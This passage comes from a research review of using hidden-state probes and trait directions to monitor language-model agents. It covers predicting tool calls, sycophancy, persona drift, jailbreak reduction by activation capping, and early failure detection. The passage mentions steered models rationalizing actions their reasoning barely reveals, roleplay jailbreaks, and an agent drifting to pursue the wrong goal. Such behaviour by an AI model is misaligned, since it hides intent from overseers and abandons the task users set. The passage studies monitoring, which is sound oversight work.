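Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the reasoning with and without steering and sorted the differences into six categories. The two judges agreed on the category for 161 of the 215 flips in which steering added a tool call. In 156 of those 161, the model either invented facts to support the call or acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. In the "Baby Shark" example, the unsteered model explains that it cannot play music. The steered model notes the same limitation, then concludes that it should set the volume to 100.

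Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalization and argue that it undermines written reasoning as an explanation of behavior. However, some of the rationalization results from the test itself, because if no tool fits the request, reasoning that ends in a tool call must include made-up details or leave something out.

When steering removed a tool call, the reasoning was more likely to show signs of trouble. Given a request to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model calls the search tool after five sentences. The steered model's response is nearly three times as long, dwells on whether the city needs a state after its name, and includes a request for more details from the user. The judges agreed on 88 flips of this kind. The reasoning hedged or wavered in 61 of them, but in 23 it fluently justified the new action without visible conflict. Those 23 should concern someone who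 monitors only the transcript, although they result from artificial steering and don't show how often a model's own decisions leave so little trace.

### Predicting behavior from the prompt alone

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, applied the same idea to a wider range of behavior. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B, to predict something about the whole response. One probe predicted which of two options the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Its accuracy varied widely between sets of questions, so Ashok and May let the probe abstain when it was unsure. Their procedure builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method for deciding when a classifier is confident enough:

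1. Run the model on many prompts, and record the hidden state and the eventual behavior for each.
2. Train the probe on some of these records. It returns a probability for each possible behavior, and the highest one is its confidence.
3. On records kept out of training, measure how accurate the probe is when its confidence is at least q, for each possible threshold q.
4. Choose the lowest q at which that accuracy reaches a target, here 90%. If no threshold reaches the target, the probe always abstains.
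5. For a new prompt, accept the probe's prediction if its confidence is at least q. Otherwise let the model write its response as usual.

Suppose that the researchers keep 1,000 prompts out of training and find the following:

| Threshold q | Predictions made | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 516 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 364 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 192 | 96% |

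Of these thresholds, 0.8 is the lowest that reaches 90%. At that threshold, the probe would make a prediction for about 40% of new prompts and abstain on the rest.

How often Ashok and May's probes were confident enough to make a prediction depended on the behavior. When predicting whether the model would refuse a request, the probe made a prediction for 83% of a mixture of malicious and harmless requests. When predicting whether the model would decline to answer a question, it made a prediction for 44% of one set of questions and 15% of another, both of which included unanswerable questions. More than 90% of the predictions were right on each of these three datasets. When predicting how confident the model would be in its own answer, the probes typically made a prediction for only about 4% of prompts.

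On 27 text-classification datasets, the system skipped the model's reasoning and returned the probe's prediction when the probe's confidence was high. This reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%.

Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on the error rate only if the new prompts are exchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold, which roughly means that both come from the same mix of prompts. Accuracy can also fall below the target in practice. When the probes predicted whether the model would follow a required data format, their accuracy fell as low as 84% on one dataset, and on another they abstained every time.

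Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks by 91%. Such a system will also stop some harmless requests, so the 91% means little without the false-alarm rate. Attackers also have good reason to write prompts unlike those used to set the threshold, and the guarantee doesn't apply to such prompts.

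Ashok and May found that the probes did slightly worse when the model's output was longer, with a weak correlation of about −0.06. They measured this on single responses, so it is little evidence of how probes would perform over a run with dozens of tool calls. The probes became more accurate with model size across Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

### Whether the answer will be right

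A probe can predict which option a model will choose without predicting whether that option is correct. Ashok and May's probes performed close to chance when predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They suggest that a probe cannot detect an error when that requires knowledge the model lacks. If a model has learned a false fact, its hidden states may look much the same as when it is right.

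Esakkiraja and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden states of reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct early enough for a system to stop the reasoning and save computation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained probes to predict success on math and coding tasks from hidden states recorded before the model wrote anything. The probes predicted success substantially better than question length and TF-IDF, a weighted count of the words in the question. The tool-use results need a similar comparison with visible text, though a stronger test would compare the probes with another language model that reads the same question.

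These results need not conflict with Ashok and May's. A model may be able to represent that a math problem is hard even when it cannot represent that a fact it recalls is false. But a probe that mainly detects hard problems has the same weakness as Probe A in the hypothetical coding run.

Boppana and colleagues (2026) used probes to identify when a model had settled on an answer but was still writing out reasoning, some of which they consider performative. In such cases, a probe could reveal the answer well before the transcript did. Like Zhang and colleagues, they largely wanted to avoid unnecessary reasoning. An early signal is useful for that even when the answer is correct, but a drift monitor has to detect whether something is going wrong.

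### The next few moves

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read several future actions at once. Their agent, built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, moves through a grid with walls toward a goal square. It sees the whole grid as text, reasons in writing, and moves one square at a time up, down, left or right.

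The researchers recorded three hidden states just before the agent began to reason and three just before it wrote its first move. They trained a small neural network on each set to predict up to the next ten moves. Such a network is more powerful than a linear probe, which raises the risk that it was solving the maze itself. To limit this risk, the researchers made it predict all the moves at once, so it could not work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. They also tried networks of three sizes. If the network were doing the navigation, one might expect the largest to perform best, but it did not do so consistently.

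A prediction of N moves counted as correct only if every move was right. The two-layer network, the best overall, predicted the next move with 66.49% accuracy from the states after reasoning and 41.5% from the states before. The states after reasoning kept their advantage for sequences of up to four moves. From five moves on, the states before reasoning did better, with 7.3% accuracy for five moves, 5.0% for six and 3.8% for seven. Random guessing would get seven moves right with probability

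0.25^7 = 0.00006, or 0.006%

The reversal probably occurs because the model needs different information at the two moments. Before reasoning, it has just read the grid. A separate probe could reconstruct the contents of the grid's squares from the hidden states at this point with about 75% accuracy, including the rough positions of the agent and the goal. If the goal is far to the right and slightly up, these positions are enough to guess that most of the coming moves will go right, but not whether the first will go right or up. After reasoning, the model has to write a particular move. The states then indicate that move more clearly, while the accuracy of the reconstructed grid falls to about 60%.

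Arghal and colleagues offer this shift toward the next action as one interpretation. Such a shift would not mean the model has lost the longer plan. The grid is still in its input, and later tokens can draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, so the information may be harder to read only at the few tokens the researchers examined.

The comparison with random guessing makes the seven-move result look more impressive than it is, because moves in a grid are not independent. If an agent repeated its previous move 70% of the time, picking one direction at random and predicting it for all seven moves would be right 2.9% of the time (0.25 × 0.7^6), close to the 3.8% result. The 70% is an assumption, but it shows why a baseline based on typical paths would be more informative. The test set contained 300 runs, so 3.8% is also at most about a dozen correct predictions.

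The 66.49% figure has a different problem, which is that by the end of the reasoning the model assigns a probability close to 1 to its next move. Its ordinary output probabilities therefore predict that move far more reliably than the network does, and the written reasoning may already state it.

Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on the grid that the probe reconstructed. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, with the agent still trying to reach its goal. This matters for drift because a wrong move alone doesn't show whether the agent has an inaccurate picture of the grid or has stopped pursuing the goal. The evidence is only suggestive, because two of the four possible moves are often good in an open grid, so a wrong move would sometimes be right on an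 inaccurate reconstruction by chance.

The researchers had little success showing that the hidden states caused the agent's choices. They replaced hidden states with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the states in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or immediately before the action. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked had no effect. The probes could decode information about the grid from those tokens, but there is no evidence that the model relied on the information there.

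### From one response to a long run

This is reasonable evidence for prediction, the weakest of the three claims, some tokens or a few actions ahead. Even that much warning could be useful. If a probe fires before an agent starts to reason and the bad action comes in the same step, the lead time is zero steps. But the software has not yet carried out the action, so a monitor could still stop the agent from deleting a file or sending an email.

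None of these experiments followed an internal measure through a long run. Each tool-use example contains a single decision, and Arghal and colleagues' move predictions start from one point in each run. An agent that works for 50 steps receives new information after every action, which may change what it does next, so a reading at step 1 that correctly predicts the first tool call may be irrelevant by step 30. Whether probes can predict the failure of a whole run is a separate question with its own evidence.

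A probe that predicts tool calls may also fail to distinguish appropriate calls from unauthorized ones. If the user asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, the probe should give a high score for a tool call before the agent writes anything, and the agent should make the call. The score could be just as high when an agent is about to search a mailbox it has no permission to open. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to train the probe on whether an action departs from the assigned task, which depends on the instructions as well as the action.

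## Do activation projections predict behavior on later turns?

Researchers can test whether a model's hidden states on one turn of a conversation predict what it writes on the next. Most who have tried this have projected the hidden states onto directions for character traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their evidence comes mainly from chats, where the concern is that the model will slip out of character, which is a different problem from an agent abandoning its task.

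### Making and reading a trait direction

The usual recipe comes from work on "persona vectors" by Chen and colleagues (2025). As Zeng, Emami and Choi explain in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), researchers instruct a model to show a trait in one set of responses and to avoid it in another. They average the hidden states over the tokens of each response, and then over each set. The trait direction is the difference:

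v = mean hidden state with the trait − mean hidden state without it

Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their tool-call direction by the same kind of subtraction. If the two means are (5, 2) and (1, −1), then v is (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing v by its length gives (0.8, 0.6), the direction in the earlier two-number example.

The method requires examples of the trait, and a safety-trained model may refuse to produce them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would not produce any "evil" responses, so Zeng and colleagues had to extract the "evil" direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model.

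Researchers either average the projection over the tokens of a response or read it at the last token of the prompt. The average is available only after the model has written the response, so it can predict behavior only from the next turn on. The last-token reading is available before the response, but it may contain less information. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes on four reasoning models predicted sycophancy from the prompt's last token with 55–68% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose to 73–78% by the sentence in which the model committed to the user's suggestion. The paper concludes that the bias is not encoded in the prompt, which is too strong given that one probe reached 68%. But sycophancy seems much harder to predict in advance than tool calls. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a sycophancy direction barely distinguished cases where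 pushback was central from cases where it was absent (AUROC 0.57).

### Trait scores before a chat begins

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) showed projections to people designing chatbots. Eighty participants each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot. The software ran the prompt through a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and projected the hidden state at the prompt's last token onto eight trait directions, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. About half of the participants saw a chart of the scores before chatting.

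To check the scores, the researchers had another language model write 25 system prompts for each trait, expressing the trait at levels from 1 to 5. They measured R², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. R² was 0.73–0.90 for five traits, including empathy and toxicity; 0.56–0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement; and 0.34 for hallucination. These figures are slightly high because the researchers chose the layer that gave the best average on the same prompts.

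More importantly, the figures measure how well a score recovers the trait level the prompt was written to express, not how strongly the chatbot expressed the trait once someone talked to it. Participants' own predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits, which Karny and colleagues take as evidence that people misjudge their chatbots. But the predictions were compared only with the scores, so the participants may have been right in some cases. Participants who saw the chart trusted their chatbots more than those who didn't (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale), but they revised their prompts no more often and ended up with similar chatbots.

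A follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), updated the scores after every user message, before the model replied. It used a larger model and 100 test prompts per trait, and R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits. In a trial with 246 people, judgments of the chatbot's traits were closer to the scores among those who saw the live chart than among those who saw a fixed chart or none.

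Both validations compare different system prompts, which can make a projection look better at prediction than it is. A prompt that tells the model to flatter people raises the projection and also makes most of its replies flattering. Across many prompts, projection and flattery will correlate strongly, even if the projection cannot identify which replies under a single prompt will be the most flattering. Probe A has the same weakness, but with tasks instead of system prompts. The follow-up scored each prompt on 20 questions, but the target level was the same for all 20, so its R² cannot measure prediction within a prompt. A monitor for a deployed chatbot has to predict behavior within a prompt, because the system prompt usually stays the same while the behavior changes.

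### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how close a model is to its default character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. This property is broader than a single trait, and they measured it in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost. For each role they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. A language model judged whether each response really played the role, and the researchers averaged the hidden states of those that did, usually at the middle layer. They did the same for 1,200 responses in which the model behaved normally. The axis is again a difference of means:

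Assistant Axis = mean for the default assistant − mean over the role-playing characters

A high projection onto the Assistant Axis means that the model is close to its default. To check that this axis matters, the researchers compared it with the direction along which the roles differed most. The two were similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction). The default assistant lay almost at one end of the latter direction, near roles such as evaluator and consultant, with bards and ghosts toward the other end. Still, all the directions that distinguish roles together accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in hidden states during ordinary chats.

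Next, the researchers had other language models talk to the three models as simulated users. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain. The three models got no system prompt or instruction to play a role. In coding and writing, the average projection drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant range. In therapy and philosophy, it fell much further. This happened in all three models and with each of the three simulated users, so it probably isn't specific to one pairing.

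But a smooth average can hide erratic movement within individual conversations. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue for opposite choices over ten rounds, and projected their hidden states onto a direction for agreement. Within a conversation, the projection switched between rising and falling at 54–71% of turns on average, depending on the model and the topic. A sequence of independent random numbers would switch direction two-thirds of the time. Averaged over many conversations, the same projection closely tracked how often the models agreed. When a model switched positions, it stated the new one before the projection had fully shifted. Lu and colleagues average over all the tokens in a response, which should reduce the noise, but a monitor still has to work on one conversation at a time.

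### From one turn to the next

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the projection on one turn predicts harmful behavior on the next. They combined the 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns, and recorded the average projection of each response. They then followed each first turn, separately, with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. This gave 1.21 million combinations per model, and a language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

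Harmful answers followed more often when the first response was further from the assistant end (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The projection therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness.

This is a real prediction across turns, but the role prompt stays in the conversation and can explain both measurements. An instruction to play a demon moves the first response away from the assistant and makes the second more harmful, so a reader could make the same prediction from the instruction alone. The 2,750 first turns also come from only 275 roles, so much of the correlation may reflect differences between roles. A stricter test would be whether, among the ten first turns of the same role, those with lower projections led to more harmful answers.

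The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the default assistant on the axis, but the demon gives harmful answers more often, so distance alone doesn't show which role the model has taken on. Projections near the assistant end are more informative, since responses there were very rarely followed by harmful ones. A monitor could therefore treat a high projection as reassurance, at least for this kind of harm, and a low one as a reason to look more closely.

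### Does the projection just follow the latest message?

An internal change that built up over several turns before the behavior changed would give an early warning, but one of Lu and colleagues' results makes such a buildup less likely. They converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) and used each one to predict the projection of the response that followed. The latest message predicted the response's position on the axis well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous position poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

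Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the most recent message and less on its previous position. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away.

The same numbers could also arise because the messages indicate what kind of conversation it is. Suppose responses average 10 on the axis in coding chats and 4 in therapy chats, and fluctuate randomly around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. If there are equal numbers of each, the difference between the two averages contributes 9 to the variance and the fluctuations contribute 4. A predictor that only recognized the kind of chat would have an R² of 9/13, or 0.69, for the position. Its R² for the change between turns would be zero, because the kind of chat stays the same.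 The regression pooled all the conversations, so the high R² doesn't prove that each new message resets the projection.

More direct evidence shows that single messages can move projections. In the follow-up study by Karny and colleagues, a message written to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 to 0.69 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Messages written to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06 to 0.14. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen was playing a broker of inside information, and its projection was far from the assistant end. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the normal range, and Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of its attempts.

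Separating the effect of the message from that of the history requires keeping one fixed and varying the other. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then asked the model the same questions at different points in a conversation that other models or people had written. In one conversation, the model's character makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

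The classifier still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras its scores reversed, and false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero. Since the questions hadn't changed, the conversation history must have caused the shift. Such shifts can also happen quickly. When the model had to argue both sides of a debate about AI consciousness, the scores swung back and forth each time it switched sides.

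Monitoring is also difficult because the meaning of the direction can change during a conversation. A monitor whose threshold was set on short chats could classify a false statement as true after several turns of role-play. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They tested only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be dramatic, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use.

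Scripted users offer another way to control what the model reads. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on early hidden states to predict whether a model would later give in to pressure. In one example, the model corrects a claim that swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps, holds its position through three rounds of objections, and gives in on turn 5. The script fixes the objections in advance, so the model's replies cannot affect how hard the user pushes. They could in Lu and colleagues' conversations, where the simulated user read each reply before writing the next message.

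### Steering and capping

Steering experiments show that the Assistant Axis influences behavior as well as correlating with it. When Lu and colleagues pushed hidden states away from the assistant end, the models more often took on other identities. For example, Qwen, told to act as a debugger, introduced itself as a software developer named Alex Carter. Pushing toward the assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character, which succeeded 65–89% of the time without steering.

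Constant steering changes every response, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a floor τ:

h_new = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one. If v = (0.8, 0.6) and the floor is 2.5, the state (3, 1) has a projection of 3.0 and stays as it is. The state (1, 2) has a projection of 2.0, which is 0.5 below the floor, so capping adds 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6). The result is (1.4, 2.3), with a projection of 2.5.

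The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-playing data, close to the average for the default assistant. Capping was useful only when applied to several layers at once, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings based on these same evaluations, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Most of the jailbreaks worked before capping, so many still succeeded after the reduction.

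Capping also helped in a few long conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, and Llama's projection slowly fell until the model endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, but weaker evidence that a falling projection gives early warning of drift, because the user's messages were also becoming more alarming as the projection fell.

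### Conversations and task runs

An agent mostly reads search results, error messages and file contents, whereas a chat partner in these conversations can flatter or plead with the model on every turn. Technical requests and well-defined tasks kept Lu and colleagues' models closest to the assistant end. Their conversations also lasted at most 15 turns, and none of the three models reasoned in writing before answering.

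In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models' character using 57 long sessions in which people had used coding agents. They gave a model the accumulated text from various points in a session and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Models tended to reply that they had no preferences after the filler, but were more likely to name a favorite after a real session.

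In one session tested on 23 models, 17 moved away from the default assistant by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift often came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it after the first agent step and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 showed none in 1,500 steps. Across all sessions, the average shift was small, and its sign depended on which language model scored it.

The change in character did not make the agents worse at their task. At 25 points in the session, Ding and colleagues had three models choose the next tool call. The models' choices matched the original agent's more closely after the real session than after text from an unrelated session. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to information in the real session, such as file names and error messages. When they scored missing or unreadable tool calls as failures, the improvement remained statistically significant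 for only one model.

They also tested the Assistant Axis on Qwen 3 32B. Adding the axis to the model's hidden states brought the projection back toward normal, but the answers did not become more like the default assistant's. Restoring the projection therefore does not always restore the behavior. The test used a single layer and only three steering strengths, so it doesn't overturn Lu and colleagues' results.

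An agent can also drift from its task while keeping its assistant persona. In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, an agent drifted by buying stocks that served the wrong goal, which it could do while remaining polite and competent. Its projection onto the Assistant Axis might look normal in such a run.

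## Can a probe tell early that an agent will fail its task?

Most studies that probe agents mid-task try to predict failure. A simulator can check automatically whether the agent made the right item or bought the right product, so researchers can label hundreds of runs without reading them, which is rarely possible for drift. Probes have predicted failure from as early as the agent's first action, but it is much less clear that they detect a particular run going wrong, because their predictions may only reflect how hard the task is.

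### Signals after the first action

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in two text-based simulations. In TextCraft, the agent follows recipes to make a target item, which often requires making several other items first. In WebShop, it searches an online store and tries to buy a product that matches a request. The researchers ran each of three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B) 800 times in each simulation. TextCraft had 100 tasks, with eight runs per task and a limit of 20 steps per run. WebShop had 200 tasks, with four runs per task and a limit of 10 steps per run.

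They trained a separate linear probe for each of the first six steps to predict whether the run would eventually fail. Each probe took as input the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action and was tested only on tasks it had not been trained on.

In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC at step 1 was already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. Probes took longer to become informative in WebShop. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC rose from 0.591 at step 1 to 0.896 at step 3 and later exceeded 0.92. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe became informative only after step 2.

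For comparison, Ruan and colleagues trained a classifier on easily computed behavioral features: the probability the model assigned to its own action tokens (in the current and earlier steps), the number of tokens generated, the context length, and the number of error messages received. This classifier was barely better than chance at step 1 and became informative only around steps 3 and 4, when more than a third of runs had already finished. Adding these features to the probe did not improve it.

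The hidden states therefore contain information that these features lack, but the features capture little of the transcript. None of them describes the task or what the agent did, and at step 1 there are no earlier error messages to count. Someone who saw that a recipe needed six intermediate items could guess that the run was likely to fail. A classifier trained on the task description would have been a fairer baseline at step 1.

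### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

Ruan and colleagues used the probes to save computation. After each of the first six steps, software compares the probe's failure score with a threshold for that step and stops the run if the score is higher. They call this series of checks a cascade.

The costly mistake is to stop a run that would have succeeded. The researchers therefore set a target for success recall, which is the share of successful runs that pass all six checks. A recall of 90% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 10% per successful run. They chose the thresholds as follows:

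1. Set aside 20% of the tasks for calibrating thresholds, 20% for comparing possible cascades and 60% for the final test.
2. Give each check its own recall budget. A budget of 0.95 means that the check should pass at least 95% of the successful runs that reach it.
3. Find the lowest threshold that meets the budget with 95% confidence. If 98 of 100 successful runs pass, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 93.8%, so the threshold does not meet a budget of 0.95.
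4. Try every combination of six possible budgets across the six checks, 46,656 in all. Keep those whose overall recall on the second group of tasks is at least two percentage points above the target.
5. Use the combination that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, never stop a run.

The table shows the average share of generated tokens the cascade saved over 20 random divisions of the tasks. The last column gives the best result from a single check.

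| Simulation | Model | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall | One check, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 22.0% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 8.3% |

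These figures are for probes combined with the behavioral features. The probes alone did about as well. With only the behavioral features, savings at 95% recall fell to 24.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft and 9.9% for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop.

The savings include the remaining tokens of successful runs that the cascade stopped by mistake. They do not account for the resources used to collect the training runs. The researchers did not test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would solve more tasks.

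### Guarantees for a step and for a run

As with false alarms, a guarantee for each step does not apply to the whole run, because a successful run has to pass every check. If six checks each pass 98% of successful runs, overall recall could be from 88% to 98%, depending on how much their rejections overlap. The researchers therefore had to measure recall for the whole cascade.

Average recall on the test tasks was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of simulation, model and target. But an operator has only one cascade, which can miss its target. In a separate check on Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, up to four of 20 cascades fell short, depending on the target.

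A stronger guarantee requires fixing the cascade and testing it once on new runs. The best possible result is that it lets every successful run finish. If its true recall were ρ, the probability of this happening for n successful runs would be ρ^n. To rule out a recall below 99% with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The test therefore needs at least 299 successful runs to certify 99% recall, 149 to certify 98%, and 59 to certify 95%. These minimums assume that the cascade wrongly stops none of the runs. If it stopped one, certifying 99% recall would take 473. A better probe doesn't reduce the minimums, which apply even to a cascade that never stops a run.

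An agent that succeeds 22% of the time would need about 1,350 runs to produce 299 successes. Even then, the guarantee would hold only for runs like the ones in the test.

### Two very different results on ALFWorld

Ruan and colleagues also tried the method on ALFWorld, the household simulation. The early AUROC was 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.764 for Qwen3-1.7B, each from 477 runs. At 95% recall, the cascade saved only 10.7% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

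The paper presents ALFWorld as a test of what happens when the signal is weak. But an AUROC of 0.815 is close to those that allowed large savings in TextCraft, so a shortage of successful runs probably helps explain the weaker result in ALFWorld. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 106 times, which leaves about 21 successes for calibration. Even a check that passes all 21 can only establish with 95% confidence that recall is at least 87%, so most of the stricter budgets could not be met.

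*Goal-Drift Probes*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports a far stronger signal. Its linear probes predicted failure on ALFWorld "three steps in advance" with an AUROC of 0.989. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a replication with Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.97–0.98.

The abstract places the prediction before the "failing action" but does not define that action or specify whether the three steps are counted back from it or from the end of the run. In ALFWorld, a run ends when the agent completes the task or reaches the step limit. If the steps are counted from the end, a failing agent is only three steps from the limit at the time of the prediction, and someone reading the transcript could probably predict the failure too. Predicting a specific wrong action three steps ahead would be much more impressive.

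A related concern is that the probe may be tracking position in the run, which hidden states encode on ALFWorld as well. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) recovered the step number from them almost perfectly (R² of 0.978 to 0.998). To address this, *Goal-Drift Probes* removed all linear information about the step number from the hidden states. The AUROC remained at least 0.939 in every layer, so the probe was not relying on the step number alone. The correction can leave nonlinear patterns, such as a difference between the middle of a run and its two ends, and it does not remove other signs of a long, unsuccessful search.

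Several differences between the studies could explain why one found 0.815 and the other 0.989. Model size probably isn't one of them, since both used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

The choice of test data probably explains part of the gap. The AUROC in *Goal-Drift Probes* fell from 0.989 to 0.88–0.91 on two new collections of runs with different random seeds, and it was 0.88–0.90 on a separate set of ALFWorld tasks. These lower estimates are more realistic, and they roughly halve the difference from Ruan and colleagues. Strangely, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on types of tasks the probe had not trained on, which should be a harder test than new runs. Perhaps the original collection had some peculiarity that helped the probe on every type of task.

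Much of the remaining gap may come from how far ahead of the failure the probe has to predict. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes to predict whether a coding agent's program would pass its tests a given number of steps later. For the agent built on Laguna-XS.2, the probes' AUROC on two benchmarks was about 0.77 and 0.82 for the current program, but about 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps ahead. These drops are at least as large as the original gap on ALFWorld.

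Short-range predictions can also look better than they are. In their data, a program keeps its label until the agent next edits it, and the median run had 52 steps but only two edits. A probe that only detects whether a program is currently broken can therefore appear to predict whether it will be broken three steps later. Failure may be equally easy to predict when an ALFWorld agent is already stuck in a loop.

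The labels may also differ. Ruan and colleagues labeled every step of a run with the run's final outcome. If *Goal-Drift Probes* used only states shortly before a failure as positive examples, its probe had an easier task. Testing both kinds of probe on the same runs would show how much each difference matters.

### Labels for individual steps

Kaur and colleagues labeled individual steps instead of whole runs. A step's score, r_t, is the average final reward when the agent continues from that step many times. If three of ten continuations succeed and the others earn nothing, r_t is 0.3.

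They then used conformal prediction to compare this score with those of steps already known to be successful or failing:

p_success = (successful steps with a score of r_t or lower + 1) / (successful steps + 1)

p_failure = (failing steps with a score of r_t or higher + 1) / (failing steps + 1)

A step counts as failing if p_success is below 0.1 and p_failure is at least 0.1, and as successful in the reverse case. Suppose there are 19 known steps of each kind, and a new step scores 0.3. If no successful step scored that low, p_success is 1/20, or 0.05. If eight failing steps scored at least that high, p_failure is 9/20, or 0.45, so the new step counts as failing. For a score of 0.5, both values might be 0.15, and the step would get no label. If new steps resemble the known ones, the procedure gives the wrong label to at most 10% of successful steps and at most 10% of failing steps.

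The agents used versions of Llama-2-7B trained on expert demonstrations, and each step and layer had its own probe. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of elementary science experiments, the probes' accuracy from step 2 to step 10 was 83–100% on familiar tasks and 50–100% on unfamiliar ones. On ALFWorld it was 60–95%.

These figures probably come from very few examples. Every accuracy on ALFWorld is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test examples per step. With 20 examples, an accuracy of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. Accuracy also can't include steps without a label, which a live monitor would have to score.

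On ALFWorld, probe accuracy was highest at step 2, at 95% in all four layers shown, and fell to 60–75% by step 4. A probe that tracked the progress of a run should usually become more accurate as the agent does more. At step 2 the agent has done almost nothing, so its chance of success depends mainly on the task.

In a small steering experiment in ScienceWorld, the researchers pushed the agent's hidden states towards success once, at step 3, where successful and failing runs seemed to diverge. This raised accuracy by 1.1%, or about four tasks if the test used the 360 familiar ones. Training the agent on preferences between better and worse runs raised it by 6.8%. A gain of four tasks could easily be chance, so the steering result is very weak evidence that the direction affects success.

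### The task-difficulty objection

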